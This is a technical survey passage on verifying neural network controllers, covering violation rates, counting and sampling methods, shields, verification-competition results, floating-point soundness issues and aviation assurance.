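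Searching many steps ahead is a problem even with two variables. For cruise control from up to 100 metres away, ReachECO had to plan at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible actions per step, there are about 3 × 10¹¹ sequences, and the full search was infeasible without knowledge of the braking limit. The search became practical when the researchers allowed full braking as the only repair. This shortcut works because braking is always the safest response in this task, but a car that has to choose between passing left and right has no response that is always safest.

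A closed-loop certificate also depends on the model of the environment. Li and colleagues account for disturbances by treating them as extra inputs with known bounds. Under their Lyapunov condition, the disturbance may add at most κρ to the energy at each step, or 0.1ρ when κ = 0.1. A larger disturbance can push the system out of the certified region.

The cruise-control model doesn't allow for disturbances, and it assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed and that the controlled car can brake at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity. At a more realistic 8 metres per second squared, the car would need 156 metres instead of 12.5 to eliminate a closing speed of 50 metres per second. The certified controllers would brake far too late in a real car, although the proof about the model would still be correct.

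## Violation rate: measuring how much of the input domain fails

Researchers have certified controllers for small systems and narrow properties. For a broad property of an ordinary trained controller, a verifier usually returns "violated", and it does so whether the network fails in one corner of X or almost everywhere. Corsi and colleagues, who had observed that broad properties rarely hold over a whole domain, therefore proposed measuring how much of the domain fails. They defined two shares:

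violation rate = volume of X on which the property fails / volume of X

safe rate = volume of X on which the property holds / volume of X

The share of X proven safe and the share known to fail add up to 100% if a tool can classify every input. If part of X remains undecided, the true violation rate is at least the share known to fail and at most that share plus the undecided share.

### How ProVe computes the rate

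Corsi and colleagues' tool, ProVe, works as follows:

1. It splits X into boxes.
2. For each box, it uses interval arithmetic to compute a range for every output.
3. It compares the ranges. If the forbidden action's highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some allowed action, the property holds throughout the box. If the forbidden action's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every allowed action, the property fails throughout the box.
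4. If the ranges overlap, it splits the box again, until the boxes reach a resolution limit ε.

Suppose a controller with one input x between 0 and 1 scores "left" as x and "right" as 0.6 − x, and the property requires "left" to score higher. The property fails for x below 0.3, so the violation rate is 30%. Over the whole input range, the "left" score lies in [0, 1] and the "right" score in [−0.4, 0.6]. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether the property holds. On [0.5, 1], "left" scores at least 0.5 and "right" at most 0.1, so the property holds. On [0, 0.25], "left" scores at most 0.25 and "right" at least 0.35, so it fails.

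| Smallest piece | Fails | Holds | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1/8 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 1/16 | 25% | 68.75% | 6.25% |

After four rounds of splitting, the violation rate must be between 25% and 31.25%, and only the piece around x = 0.3 is undecided. With 12 inputs, the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs is an 11-dimensional surface, so halving the width of the boxes can multiply the number of boxes that touch it by 2¹¹, or 2,048. The resolution limit ensures that splitting ends, and Corsi and colleagues set it to the precision of the laser sensor for a navigating robot.

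ProVe can process many boxes at once on a graphics processor because each box is independent. It took 19 minutes in total on 15 standard ACAS Xu properties, compared with 7 hours for Neurify, an earlier verifier. However, ProVe was slower on four of the properties.

ProVe also returns a list of the failing boxes, so software can check at every step whether the current input lies in one. Corsi and colleagues calculated that this check is fast enough for a robot arm that takes about 0.01 seconds per movement, as long as the list is short. With a violation rate of about 12%, searching the list would take about a second, which is too slow.

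### Equal rewards, unequal violation rates

Corsi and colleagues tested whether the violation rate is informative by training aircraft controllers with reinforcement learning on a version of the ACAS Xu task. They used two broad properties: never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right. From the many models that reached the maximum reward, they picked six with very different violation rates.

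| Violation rate, approximate | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.21% |
| 40% | 9.34% |
| 30% | 8.22% |
| 20% | 5.04% |
| 10% | 3.71% |
| 5% | 0.72% |

"Collision rate" is a loose term here, because the researchers compared each model's advisories with the correct ones in a dataset of dangerous encounters rather than simulating flights. The worst model therefore gave bad advice in roughly one in seven of those encounters.

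Violation rate and collision rate have a correlation of 0.98 across these models, which the reward could not have distinguished. But choosing models with evenly spaced violation rates tends to raise a correlation, and there is only one model at each level. The relationship is also uneven. The collision rate fell by 1.1 percentage points when the violation rate went from 40% to 30%, and by 3.0 when it went from 10% to 5%.

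Another model satisfied all 15 standard properties, up from ten in 2017, and still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%. Those properties evidently don't cover some dangerous encounters, as the collisions Bak and Tran found also showed. The best of the six models came close to that rate, at 0.72%, although it violated the two broad properties on about 5% of their inputs.

A controller can have a low violation rate without doing its task, like the robot that only turns left. Early in training, when Corsi and colleagues' robots had learned almost nothing and mostly stayed where they were, their safe rate was high.

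As the robots learned their tasks, the safe rate began to follow the success rate. It then became unstable, and models with the same success rate differed widely in safety. Late in training the safe rate fell overall, which Corsi and colleagues attribute to shorter and riskier paths. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) had already described this pattern, based on five training runs per task. Around epoch 25,000, the navigating robot began to pass closer to obstacles, although its success rate suggested that it had solved the task. In CartPole, the safe rate followed the reward. A designer who keeps the last model of a training run may therefore discard a safer one with the same success rate.

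### Is the violation rate an upper bound on risk?

Corsi and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. Their evidence is that, in 10,000 episodes of CartPole, a controller rarely encountered the inputs on which it failed. They had been more careful in 2020, when they wrote that the rate doesn't measure the true probability of a violation and can be higher or lower than it, because some inputs occur more often than others.

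The braking controller confirms the earlier, more careful version. After ordinary training with d = 0.02, its speed starts to rise at a distance of 0.09 instead of 0.1, so its violation rate is 10%.

Suppose the vehicle now approaches from far away and its speed follows the controller's output immediately. It enters X at half speed and slows down as it gets closer to 0.09. On the ramp,

rate of change of x = −(x − 0.09)/0.02

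so the gap between x and 0.09 shrinks exponentially but never closes. From the moment the vehicle enters X, it stays between 0.09 and 0.1. The violation rate is 10%, yet the controller violates the property in every decision it makes in X.

The vehicle also never reaches the obstacle. The same 10% therefore greatly underestimates how often the controller breaks the property and overestimates how often it crashes.

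A correct bound has to take the operating distribution into account. Let v be the violation rate and q the share of the controller's decisions in X that violate the property. If no part of X occurs more than M times as often as it would if all inputs were equally likely, then

q ≤ M·v

With M = 1, all inputs are equally likely and q equals v. In the braking example, all visits fall within a tenth of X, so M is at least 10 and the bound allows q to be 100%. Training for reward could raise M, because a robot that learns to take corners tightly spends more time near obstacles.

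### Small percentages in many dimensions

A small violation rate can also hide a wide failing region. A box that spans a share a of the range of each of n inputs has a volume of aⁿ. A box with 0.1% of the total volume therefore spans 0.001^(1/n) of each range:

| Number of inputs | Controller | Share of each input's range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Braking controller | 0.1% |
| 5 | ACAS Xu | 25% |
| 9 | Turtlebot in Amir and colleagues' study | 46% |
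| 12 | Turtlebot in Corsi and colleagues' study | 56% |

In the last row, a controller with a violation rate of 0.1% could fail across more than half the range of every laser reading and of the target's direction.

Conversely, common situations can take up almost none of the input domain's volume. The laser on Amir and colleagues' robot reads exactly 1 for anything a metre or more away, so a robot facing a single wall often gets several readings of exactly 1. But the set of inputs with even one reading of exactly 1 has zero volume. A network that fails by a clear margin on such inputs will also fail for slightly lower readings, which adds to the violation rate, though possibly very little.

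The rate also doesn't measure severity. The braking controller with the steeper ramp fails on 0.1% of X but reaches half speed there, while the one trained with a weight of 10,000 fails on 0.2% and never exceeds a speed of 0.01. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) grades how unsafe an output is, because some violations may be marginal and acceptable while others pose severe risks.

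### Why counting is harder than finding one counterexample

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) studied how to compute the violation rate exactly. Their algorithm runs a verifier twice on each box of inputs, once to look for an input that violates the property and once for one that satisfies it. If it finds both, it halves the box and repeats the process on each half. In a toy example with two input variables, each rounded to two decimals, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible combinations violate the property, a rate of 87.7%.

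A search for a counterexample can stop at the first one it finds, and anyone can check that counterexample by running the network once. Counting all the counterexamples requires resolving every box, and there is no similarly quick way to check that the total is 8,951 rather than 8,950.

Marzari and colleagues proved that the counting problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Their proof builds on Guy Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness argument, which translates a formula into a network that has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. Marzari and colleagues showed that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one counterexample, so counting the counterexamples also counts the formula's solutions.

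Exact counting can be slow even for tiny networks. It took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 units, and it didn't finish within 24 hours for networks with five inputs or for ACAS Xu property 2. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) speeds up exact counting with tighter bounds and a graphics processor, but the worst case remains just as hard.

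### Estimates with a stated confidence

Because exact counting takes long, Marzari and colleagues also developed an approximate method, CountingProVe. It repeatedly cuts X in two, with each cut meant to split the violations evenly, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. Each violation has probability 1/2ˢ of being in that piece, so multiplying the count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average, even if the cuts split the violations unevenly.

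A single run can still be far off. CountingProVe therefore lowers each estimate slightly, multiplying it by 2^(−β), and takes the smallest of t runs as its lower bound. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed its average by a given factor, each lowered estimate is too high with a probability of at most 2^(−β). The bound fails only if all t estimates are too high, which has a probability of at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Applying the same method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99% for the whole interval, but their proof supports that figure only for each bound separately and guarantees about 98.4% for both together.

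For five ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2, the intervals for the violation rate all lay between 0.45% and 5.22%. Each network therefore satisfies the property on at least 94% of the property's input domain, even though the verdict for all five is "violated".

Plain random sampling is simpler. Draw n inputs uniformly from X, run the network on each, and take the share that violates the property. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, guarantees an error of at most e with probability 1 − δ if

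n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²)

Estimating the violation rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence requires about 26,500 samples, regardless of the number of inputs or the size of the network. Estimating it to within 0.01 percentage points at the same confidence requires 10,000 times as many, or about 265 million. This is why *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists extremely rare violations among the limits of sampling.

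On one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took 246 minutes to produce an interval of 0.45% to 5.01% for the violation rate. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, later ran a million random samples on the same network and property. The sampling took 0.6 seconds and gave a rate of 0.75%, which by Hoeffding's inequality is within 0.16 percentage points of the true rate with 99% confidence. Plain sampling is the better choice here for a designer who only needs the rate.

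However, plain sampling doesn't show which regions are safe. ε-ProVe, the method in *Enumerating Safe Regions*, draws 3,500 samples from each box. It labels the box safe if all of them satisfy the property and unsafe if all of them violate it. Otherwise, it splits the box. The 2020 tool used a similar shortcut with about 20 samples per box, but without a stated confidence.

The guarantee holds because, if more than 0.5% of a box fails, the chance that 3,500 samples all miss the failing part is less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance of at least one such mistake is below 0.1%. On one of the two-input networks, ε-ProVe labelled 78.5% of the domain safe in 0.4 seconds, while exact counting gave 79.1% after 234 minutes.

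A "safe" box can still contain violations on up to 0.5% of its volume. In a navigation network with 22 inputs, which Marzari and colleagues also tested, a failing region of that size could span 79% of the box's width in every dimension. For one navigation network and one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe labelled all of X safe after a single round of samples. It would have done the same about 3% of the time if 0.1% of X had failed. Marzari and colleagues therefore checked both networks with a conventional verifier, which confirmed that neither had any violations.

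### Other input distributions

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, measure violations by probability instead of volume. Their algorithm splits X into boxes as ProVe does, but adds up the probability of each box under a distribution the user chooses. It splits the most probable undecided boxes first, because settling those narrows the bounds fastest. The bounds hold with certainty under that distribution. If all inputs are equally likely, they are bounds on the ordinary violation rate.

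In the example with "left" and "right", suppose half of all inputs in operation fall in [0, 0.25] and another 10% fall in the undecided piece from 0.25 to 0.3125. The probability of a violation is then between 50% and 60%, although the violation rate is only 30%.

The method is also fast on small networks. In a robustness test on ACAS Xu, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, also compute a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. They use samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then build regression trees from those samples to decide where to split.

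Weighting all inputs equally can be misleading when a controller has memory. The memory is a list of numbers, and most combinations of those numbers never arise from a real sequence of observations. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports an average violation rate of 23.87% on a 4×4 navigation grid when the memory is sampled uniformly, and 1.44% when only memory states that can occur are counted.

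Finding those states exactly is impractical for larger tasks, so the paper trains a classifier to recognise them from examples collected during training. With this filter, sampling gave an estimate of 1.42% on the same grid in 0.03 seconds. On a 16×16 grid the estimate was 0.79% with an error margin of 2.61 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%. The method also gives every feasible memory state the same weight, however rarely it occurs in operation.

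### Violation measures as a training cost

Sampling is fast enough to use during training. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained simulated Turtlebots with a penalty based on the violation rate. Whenever the robot enters the input set of a collision property, the algorithm samples inputs from that set. It then subtracts from the reward the share of samples for which the controller would choose the forbidden action. After each unsafe step, it also creates a property covering a small area around that state, in case the designer's list left it out.

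Averaged over three properties, 10,000 samples gave a violation rate of 76.17%, compared with 76.53% from ProVe. Sampling took 0.06 seconds, while ProVe took 157 seconds.

The researchers tested the finished controllers in an unfamiliar environment where robots could pass through obstacles at a cost:

| Training method | Goals reached | Cost of collisions | Violation measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
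| PPO with a collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| PPO with a violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| PPO with a limit on expected cost | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |

The robot trained with the violation penalty was about as safe as the one trained with the limit on cost, and it reached three times as many goals. But ProVe still found violations in the trained controllers. Compared with PPO without a penalty, the violation penalty lowered the combined violation rate of the three properties by only 10% with fixed obstacles and by 69% with moving ones. One likely reason violations remained is that the penalty changes the reward for the states the robot visits but doesn't directly correct the network's output at the sampled inputs.

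*Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach further and gives the sampled estimate a probabilistic guarantee. It reports fewer unsafe states and better performance than existing methods.

Another option is certified training, which penalises the worst violation that a verifier cannot rule out. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) does this for networks that calculate how to run a power grid. The penalty also made verification easier. For networks trained without it, the bounds on generator output were so loose that checking the output limits after training was impractical.

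## From a partial verification result to a judgement of risk

Suppose a delivery robot makes ten decisions a second, and a verifier has checked the property that it never drives forward when an obstacle is less than 0.2 metres ahead. The property holds on 98% of X by volume, fails on 1% and is undecided on the remaining 1%. An operator can't tell from these figures whether the robot is safe enough to use. That depends on whether the robot can meet the failing inputs, how often, whether someone can cause them on purpose, and what happens after a wrong decision.

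### Can the system reach the failing inputs?

Designers usually describe X as a box, with a range for each input, and a box can contain combinations of values that never occur together. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a two-dimensional map with obstacles, a task called Particle World. The network receives the distance to the nearest obstacle in four directions, the agent's position and the target's position. If all eight numbers can vary independently, X includes an input that describes an agent right beside the left-hand wall with most of the map free on its left. A failure on that input is harmless, because the agent can never be in that situation.

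A designer can't dismiss a counterexample just because it looks impossible. Proving that the system never meets the failing inputs requires an enclosure of the reachable set that contains none of them. Kresse and colleagues point out that the controller may still be safe even if the enclosure contains some.

### How often do failing inputs occur in use?

For failing inputs that the robot can reach, the operating distribution matters more than volume. Suppose an obstacle is within 0.2 metres in 1% of the robot's decisions, and the robot drives forward in one of every 10,000 of those. The probability r that a given decision violates the property is then 0.01 × 0.0001, or 10⁻⁶. If violations are independent, the chance of at least one in n decisions is

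1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Time in use | Decisions | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 3.5% |
| 10 hours | 360,000 | 30% |
| 100 hours | 3,600,000 | 97% |

Violations are rarely independent, because successive observations resemble each other and wrong decisions tend to come in bursts. If every burst lasts ten seconds and contains 100 wrong decisions, the same r means an average of 0.036 bursts in 100 hours, and the chance of at least one violation falls from 97% to 3.5%. Whether or not violations are independent, the chance is at most n × r. This limit is 3.6% for one hour, but it exceeds 100% for 100 hours and so is not useful there.

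The value of r also applies only to the place where someone measured it. In a building with narrow corridors, an obstacle might be that close in 20% of decisions instead of 1%. If the robot errs at the same rate in those situations, r is 20 times as high, and the chance of a violation in the first hour is 51%.

### Can an opponent choose the input?

Someone who wants the robot to crash can search for a failing input instead of waiting for one to occur by chance. This search can be easy with a copy of the network. In the Turtlebot study, a gradient search of 40 steps found a counterexample in two thirds of the cases where one existed.

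When an opponent can influence the inputs, the risk depends on what the opponent can change. A person who puts boxes in a corridor can alter the laser readings but perhaps not the target's position. The designer should define the set of all inputs that person could cause and require the property to hold for every one of them, however rarely they occur in normal use.

Routine can have the same effect without any malice. If a worker leaves a trolley in the same spot every evening and the robot misjudges it there, the robot faces a failing input every evening, even if failing inputs make up only a tiny share of X.

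### Can a later decision correct the error?

A single wrong decision may do no harm if the controller can still recover. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the probability that a controlled system reaches a failure state within k steps:

F(s, k) = Σ P(s′ | s) · F(s′, k − 1)

F is 1 in a failure state and 0 in any other state when no steps remain. In the model, the environment is known and deterministic, and the randomness comes from faults in carrying out actions. For example, a command may have no effect, or the machine may carry it out twice. The method groups states into boxes and assumes the worst possible behaviour within each box, which gives an upper limit on the failure probability for every region of starting states.

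Suppose a vehicle has to brake, and each brake command independently has a 1% chance of having no effect. If there is time for only one command, the probability that the vehicle fails to brake is 0.01. If there is time for three, the probability that all of them fail is 0.01³, or 10⁻⁶.

The network's own errors don't shrink in this way. A deterministic network always gives the same output for the same input, so another attempt helps only if the vehicle has moved to a state where the network's output is correct. The Turtlebot controllers caught in the alternating loop never reached such a state.

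### Five policies without a collision in 100 trials

Test runs are the usual alternative to verification. In Particle World, Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents that differed only in their random seed, and picked the five that performed best, with success rates between 91.3% and 97.3%. None of the five collided in 100 random trials.

A policy that collides in 3% of trials completes 100 trials without a collision about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). So 100 trials without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below about 3%. After n such trials, this upper bound is roughly 3/n. A robot that has a 3% collision rate per trip and makes 20 trips a day has a 46% chance of colliding on any given day.

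Choosing the best of many policies weakens the evidence further. If all 250 had a 3% collision rate, about 12 would still complete 100 trials without a collision.

Corsi and colleagues then ran a verifier on the five policies. The property forbids the agent from stepping further towards an obstacle than the distance to it, wherever the agent and the target are. The verifier found a violation in every policy.

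| Policy | Collisions in 100 trials | Collision rate in a separate measurement | Actions replaced by a full shield | Time for which a restricted shield was active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 12 | 0 | 0.33% | 9.6% | 28.6% |
| Seed 66 | 0 | 0.21% | 5.6% | 32.4% |
| Seed 239 | 0 | 0.27% | 5.3% | 44.5% |
| Seed 251 | 0 | 0.41% | 11.0% | 37.6% |
| Seed 258 | 0 | 0.62% | 10.9% | 33.8% |

The collision rates are consistent with both the collision-free trials and the verifier's result. If they are percentages of trials, each policy had a 54% to 81% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision. The chance that all five would do so was about 16%.

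### A shield for the unproven regions

A shield that checks every decision prevented all collisions in Particle World, but it made the policies take 31 to 40 times as much computing time. Corsi and colleagues reduced this by using the shield only where the network isn't known to be safe:

1. ε-ProVe, the sampling tool described in the previous section, divides the input domain into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that are not.
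2. The verifier Marabou checks every box labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box is relabelled unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000 per policy, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
4. At each decision, the software checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe box and calls the shield only if it does.

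The restricted shield was active 29% to 45% of the time, and the policies needed 13 to 22 times as much computing time as they did without a shield. Most of the inputs the restricted shield checked probably needed no correction, since even the full shield replaced only 5% to 11% of actions. Replacements were still far more common than collisions had been without a shield, possibly because the shield rejects some harmless actions or because an agent held back at a wall keeps attempting the same move.

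In a second task, where a robot navigated with a laser scanner, the restricted shield was active 1% to 3% of the time with three policies and more than half the time with two others. Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step for this task to save time, so the boxes labelled safe have only ε-ProVe's probabilistic guarantee. The robot could also hit an obstacle that lies between two laser beams, because the property covers only what the sensors detect.

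### Probabilistic properties or a proof for every input

A designer could also stop asking for a property that holds everywhere. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, propose stating correctness as a probability:

P(N(x) lies in Y) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from D

D is the distribution of inputs in use, and δ is the failure probability the designer accepts. A single counterexample doesn't disprove such a property, and establishing it doesn't require a proof for every input.

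Mangal and colleagues argue that people use neural networks precisely where nobody can completely define correct behaviour. If a network lacks robustness only on very unlikely inputs, it may still be reasonable to call it robust. They add that because training is random, a trained network is very unlikely to be correct on every input.

The way neural controllers are trained explains why they rarely satisfy a safety property everywhere, but it doesn't make full satisfaction unnecessary. Training can achieve it for some properties, as Lin and colleagues' repaired ACAS Xu networks show. Training involves randomness, but a finished network fails on the same inputs every time, including any that a user or an opponent can repeat.

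Relying on D is a bigger problem. Designers have to estimate it from data, which contains the least information about rare situations. A situation that occurs on average once in 10,000 observations is missing from 37% of datasets of 10,000 independent observations. D also changes when the robot moves to another building or when retraining changes its routes. A proof for every input in X remains valid after these changes, as long as the new inputs still lie in X.

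Requiring such a proof also has a weakness, because the result depends on how the designer chose X. X can be large enough to include irrelevant inputs or small enough to leave out real dangers. The ACAS Xu networks violated property 2 in ways their developers found acceptable, and some of the collisions that Bak and Tran found lay outside all ten properties.

Whether to require a proof or accept a probability therefore depends on the consequences of an error. Where one error can cause irreversible harm, or an opponent can choose the input, a small probability of error under D offers little protection and a proof is worth the effort. For a controller that sets the sending rate of an internet connection, occasional errors can be corrected, so a probability is more informative than the verdict "violated".

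Measuring rare violations takes many samples, so Mangal and colleagues suggest combining sampling with a symbolic analysis of the network. Boetius and colleagues' method from the previous section also relies on symbolic analysis.

### What "undecided" can mean

A verifier may stop without an answer because it ran out of time, its bounds are too loose, or the network is too large for the available memory. More time helps with the first but not always with the second, as with the interval bounds in the first section.

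A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Fifteen took under 30 seconds each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. But it left 77 of 200 questions undecided for two vision transformers with only two or three layers. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the time limit for the transformers was 100 seconds and the organisers of that test had removed most of the easy questions.

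When judging risk, we have to count undecided inputs as unsafe until someone determines whether they are safe. The delivery robot's violation rate is therefore between 1% and 2%. But if the undecided region contains a common situation, such as a wall straight ahead, it may matter far more than the region known to fail.

### What verifiers settle and where they disagree

Ladner and colleagues report results for 3,373 questions in the main part of the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), showing that 1,982 properties hold and 1,182 are violated. The 94% isn't a success rate for verification in general, because the participants proposed and selected the questions.

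| Questions about | Number | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 |
| Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor controller | 80 | 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | 12 |
| Predicted settings for power grids | 69 | 68 |
| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | 60 | 38 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 |

Nearly all the undecided questions concern networks that process or generate images. The control problems are small by comparison, but whether they get settled still depends on the verifier. Vibecheck settled all 80 stability questions, while no other verifier settled more than 9 of them.

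Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One set of 60 questions included counterexamples that its designers had hidden from standard searches. α,β-CROWN answered 59 of the 60 questions correctly and lost points on the other.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. The verifier ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, taking only about a second for each, and earned full points because nobody produced a counterexample. Its answers may be right, but the team that proposed this test warns that the test may not reveal unsound verifiers, because the team had removed most questions with a known counterexample. ACT also lost points on ten answers elsewhere in the competition.

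Three verifiers gave contradictory results on a set of 50 adaptive cruise control properties. α,β-CROWN reported that 34 properties hold and 16 are violated, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each reported that 32 hold and 17 are violated. If 34 properties hold, at most 16 can be violated, so at least one property received both answers. No verifier lost points for this, probably because the rules accept counterexamples within a small numerical tolerance.

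A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a "holds" result usually comes with no equally easy check. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for the competition. Until verifiers produce such proofs, running two verifiers that use different methods gives some protection against errors in either one.

### Exact proofs and rounded programs

A correct proof may not apply to the program that runs on the robot, because of the rounding errors mentioned in the first section. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but does decrease in places in its usual 32-bit implementation. The paper tests whether tools for verifying ordinary software can check the network's code directly, including its rounding.

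Rounding errors become large when big numbers cancel. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000 + 0.03 rounds to 1,000,000. Subtracting 1,000,000 then leaves 0 instead of 0.03. If a controller computes its action scores this way, scores of 0.03 for "left" and 0.02 for "forward" both become 0, and the proof that "left" scores higher no longer guarantees that the robot will choose it. The order of operations also matters, because subtracting before adding would have kept the difference.

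Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, exploited this cancellation to obtain false certificates. The certifier under test is formally verified and computes without rounding. It certifies that all images within a chosen distance of a given image get the same predicted class. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for distances of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard distances, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search of the certified test images found none.

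Murray then added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a classifier of handwritten digits and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the network barely changes. Its accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard distance, but 24 of these certificates were false. After similar changes to the other two classifiers, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false.

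The remedy is to require a larger margin. With m(x) and K as in the calculation about room for error, a certificate that accounts for rounding needs

m(x) > K·ε + D

where D limits how much rounding can change the margin anywhere within the distance ε. Murray's certifier computes such a limit and rejected every certificate known to be false. On most of the models this cost few valid certificates.

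Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that whether a verification result holds in deployment also depends on the hardware and software environment. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to these networks.

Both attacks require someone to tamper with the network, so they are mainly a concern when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. For an ordinary controller, Murray's results suggest that rounding matters mostly where the margin is tiny. A designer can check whether rounding matters by computing the smallest margin over X and comparing it with the possible rounding error.

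### Controllers too large to verify

Corsi and colleagues write that it isn't clear how formal verification could work at all for large language models. Some evidence doesn't depend on the size of the network, however. The limit of 3/n after n trials without a failure applies to any controller, provided the trials resemble its use. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a failure in 100 hours of operation is below 1%, an operator would need about 300 such periods without a failure, or 30,000 hours. Searches for counterexamples also work on large networks, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist.

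A full shield checks only the proposed action, so it can guarantee safety without any analysis of the network, provided that it has a correct model of what each action does and a safe action is available. The overhead in Particle World is high partly because the networks there are small, with two layers of 16 units. The same shield would add a much smaller percentage to the running time of a large controller. However, using the shield only in unproven regions requires a network small enough to verify. Splitting the controller so that a small verified network chooses the final action avoids this problem for requirements that depend only on that network's inputs.

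Another option is to monitor the system during operation, which helps only if the monitor gives a warning while a safe response is still possible. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables in unknown currents. Its developers verified parts of the system in advance and used online reachability, which recalculates the reachable states during the mission, to account for uncertainty about the environment. For a robot arm designed to remove space debris, the developers wrote 20 requirements and deliberately introduced faults. Monitors detected these faults, and hardware tests revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

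### What partial evidence can support in aviation

Farrell and colleagues describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved, and aviation shows how demanding it can be. Collins Aerospace gave the competition a set of questions about networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, aiming to connect verification research with certification. In its description, Collins states that safety-critical functions need high-assurance verification methods to gain approval, and that assessing correctness and robustness is a crucial step in ruling out unintended behaviour. Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint report on formal methods for machine learning in 2023.

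Seven verifiers settled all 62 of Collins's questions, finding that 45 properties hold and 17 are violated. Many of these properties cover only inputs near randomly chosen test points, so even if all 62 had been proved to hold, much of the input domain would remain unchecked.

EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, with a probability of around 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. Confirming that rate by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. That target applies to the aircraft's systems, and a low failure rate in tests isn't enough to make a network's software acceptable.

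Partial evidence becomes more useful when an independent safeguard can catch the network's failures. Suppose the network fails dangerously at most once in 10,000 hours, and a separate monitor misses at most one in 100,000 of those failures. If the two are independent, the rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. Supporting each figure with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure and about 300,000 simulated failures, all caught by the monitor. The calculation is invalid if the network and the monitor share a weakness, for example if both depend on the same sensor.
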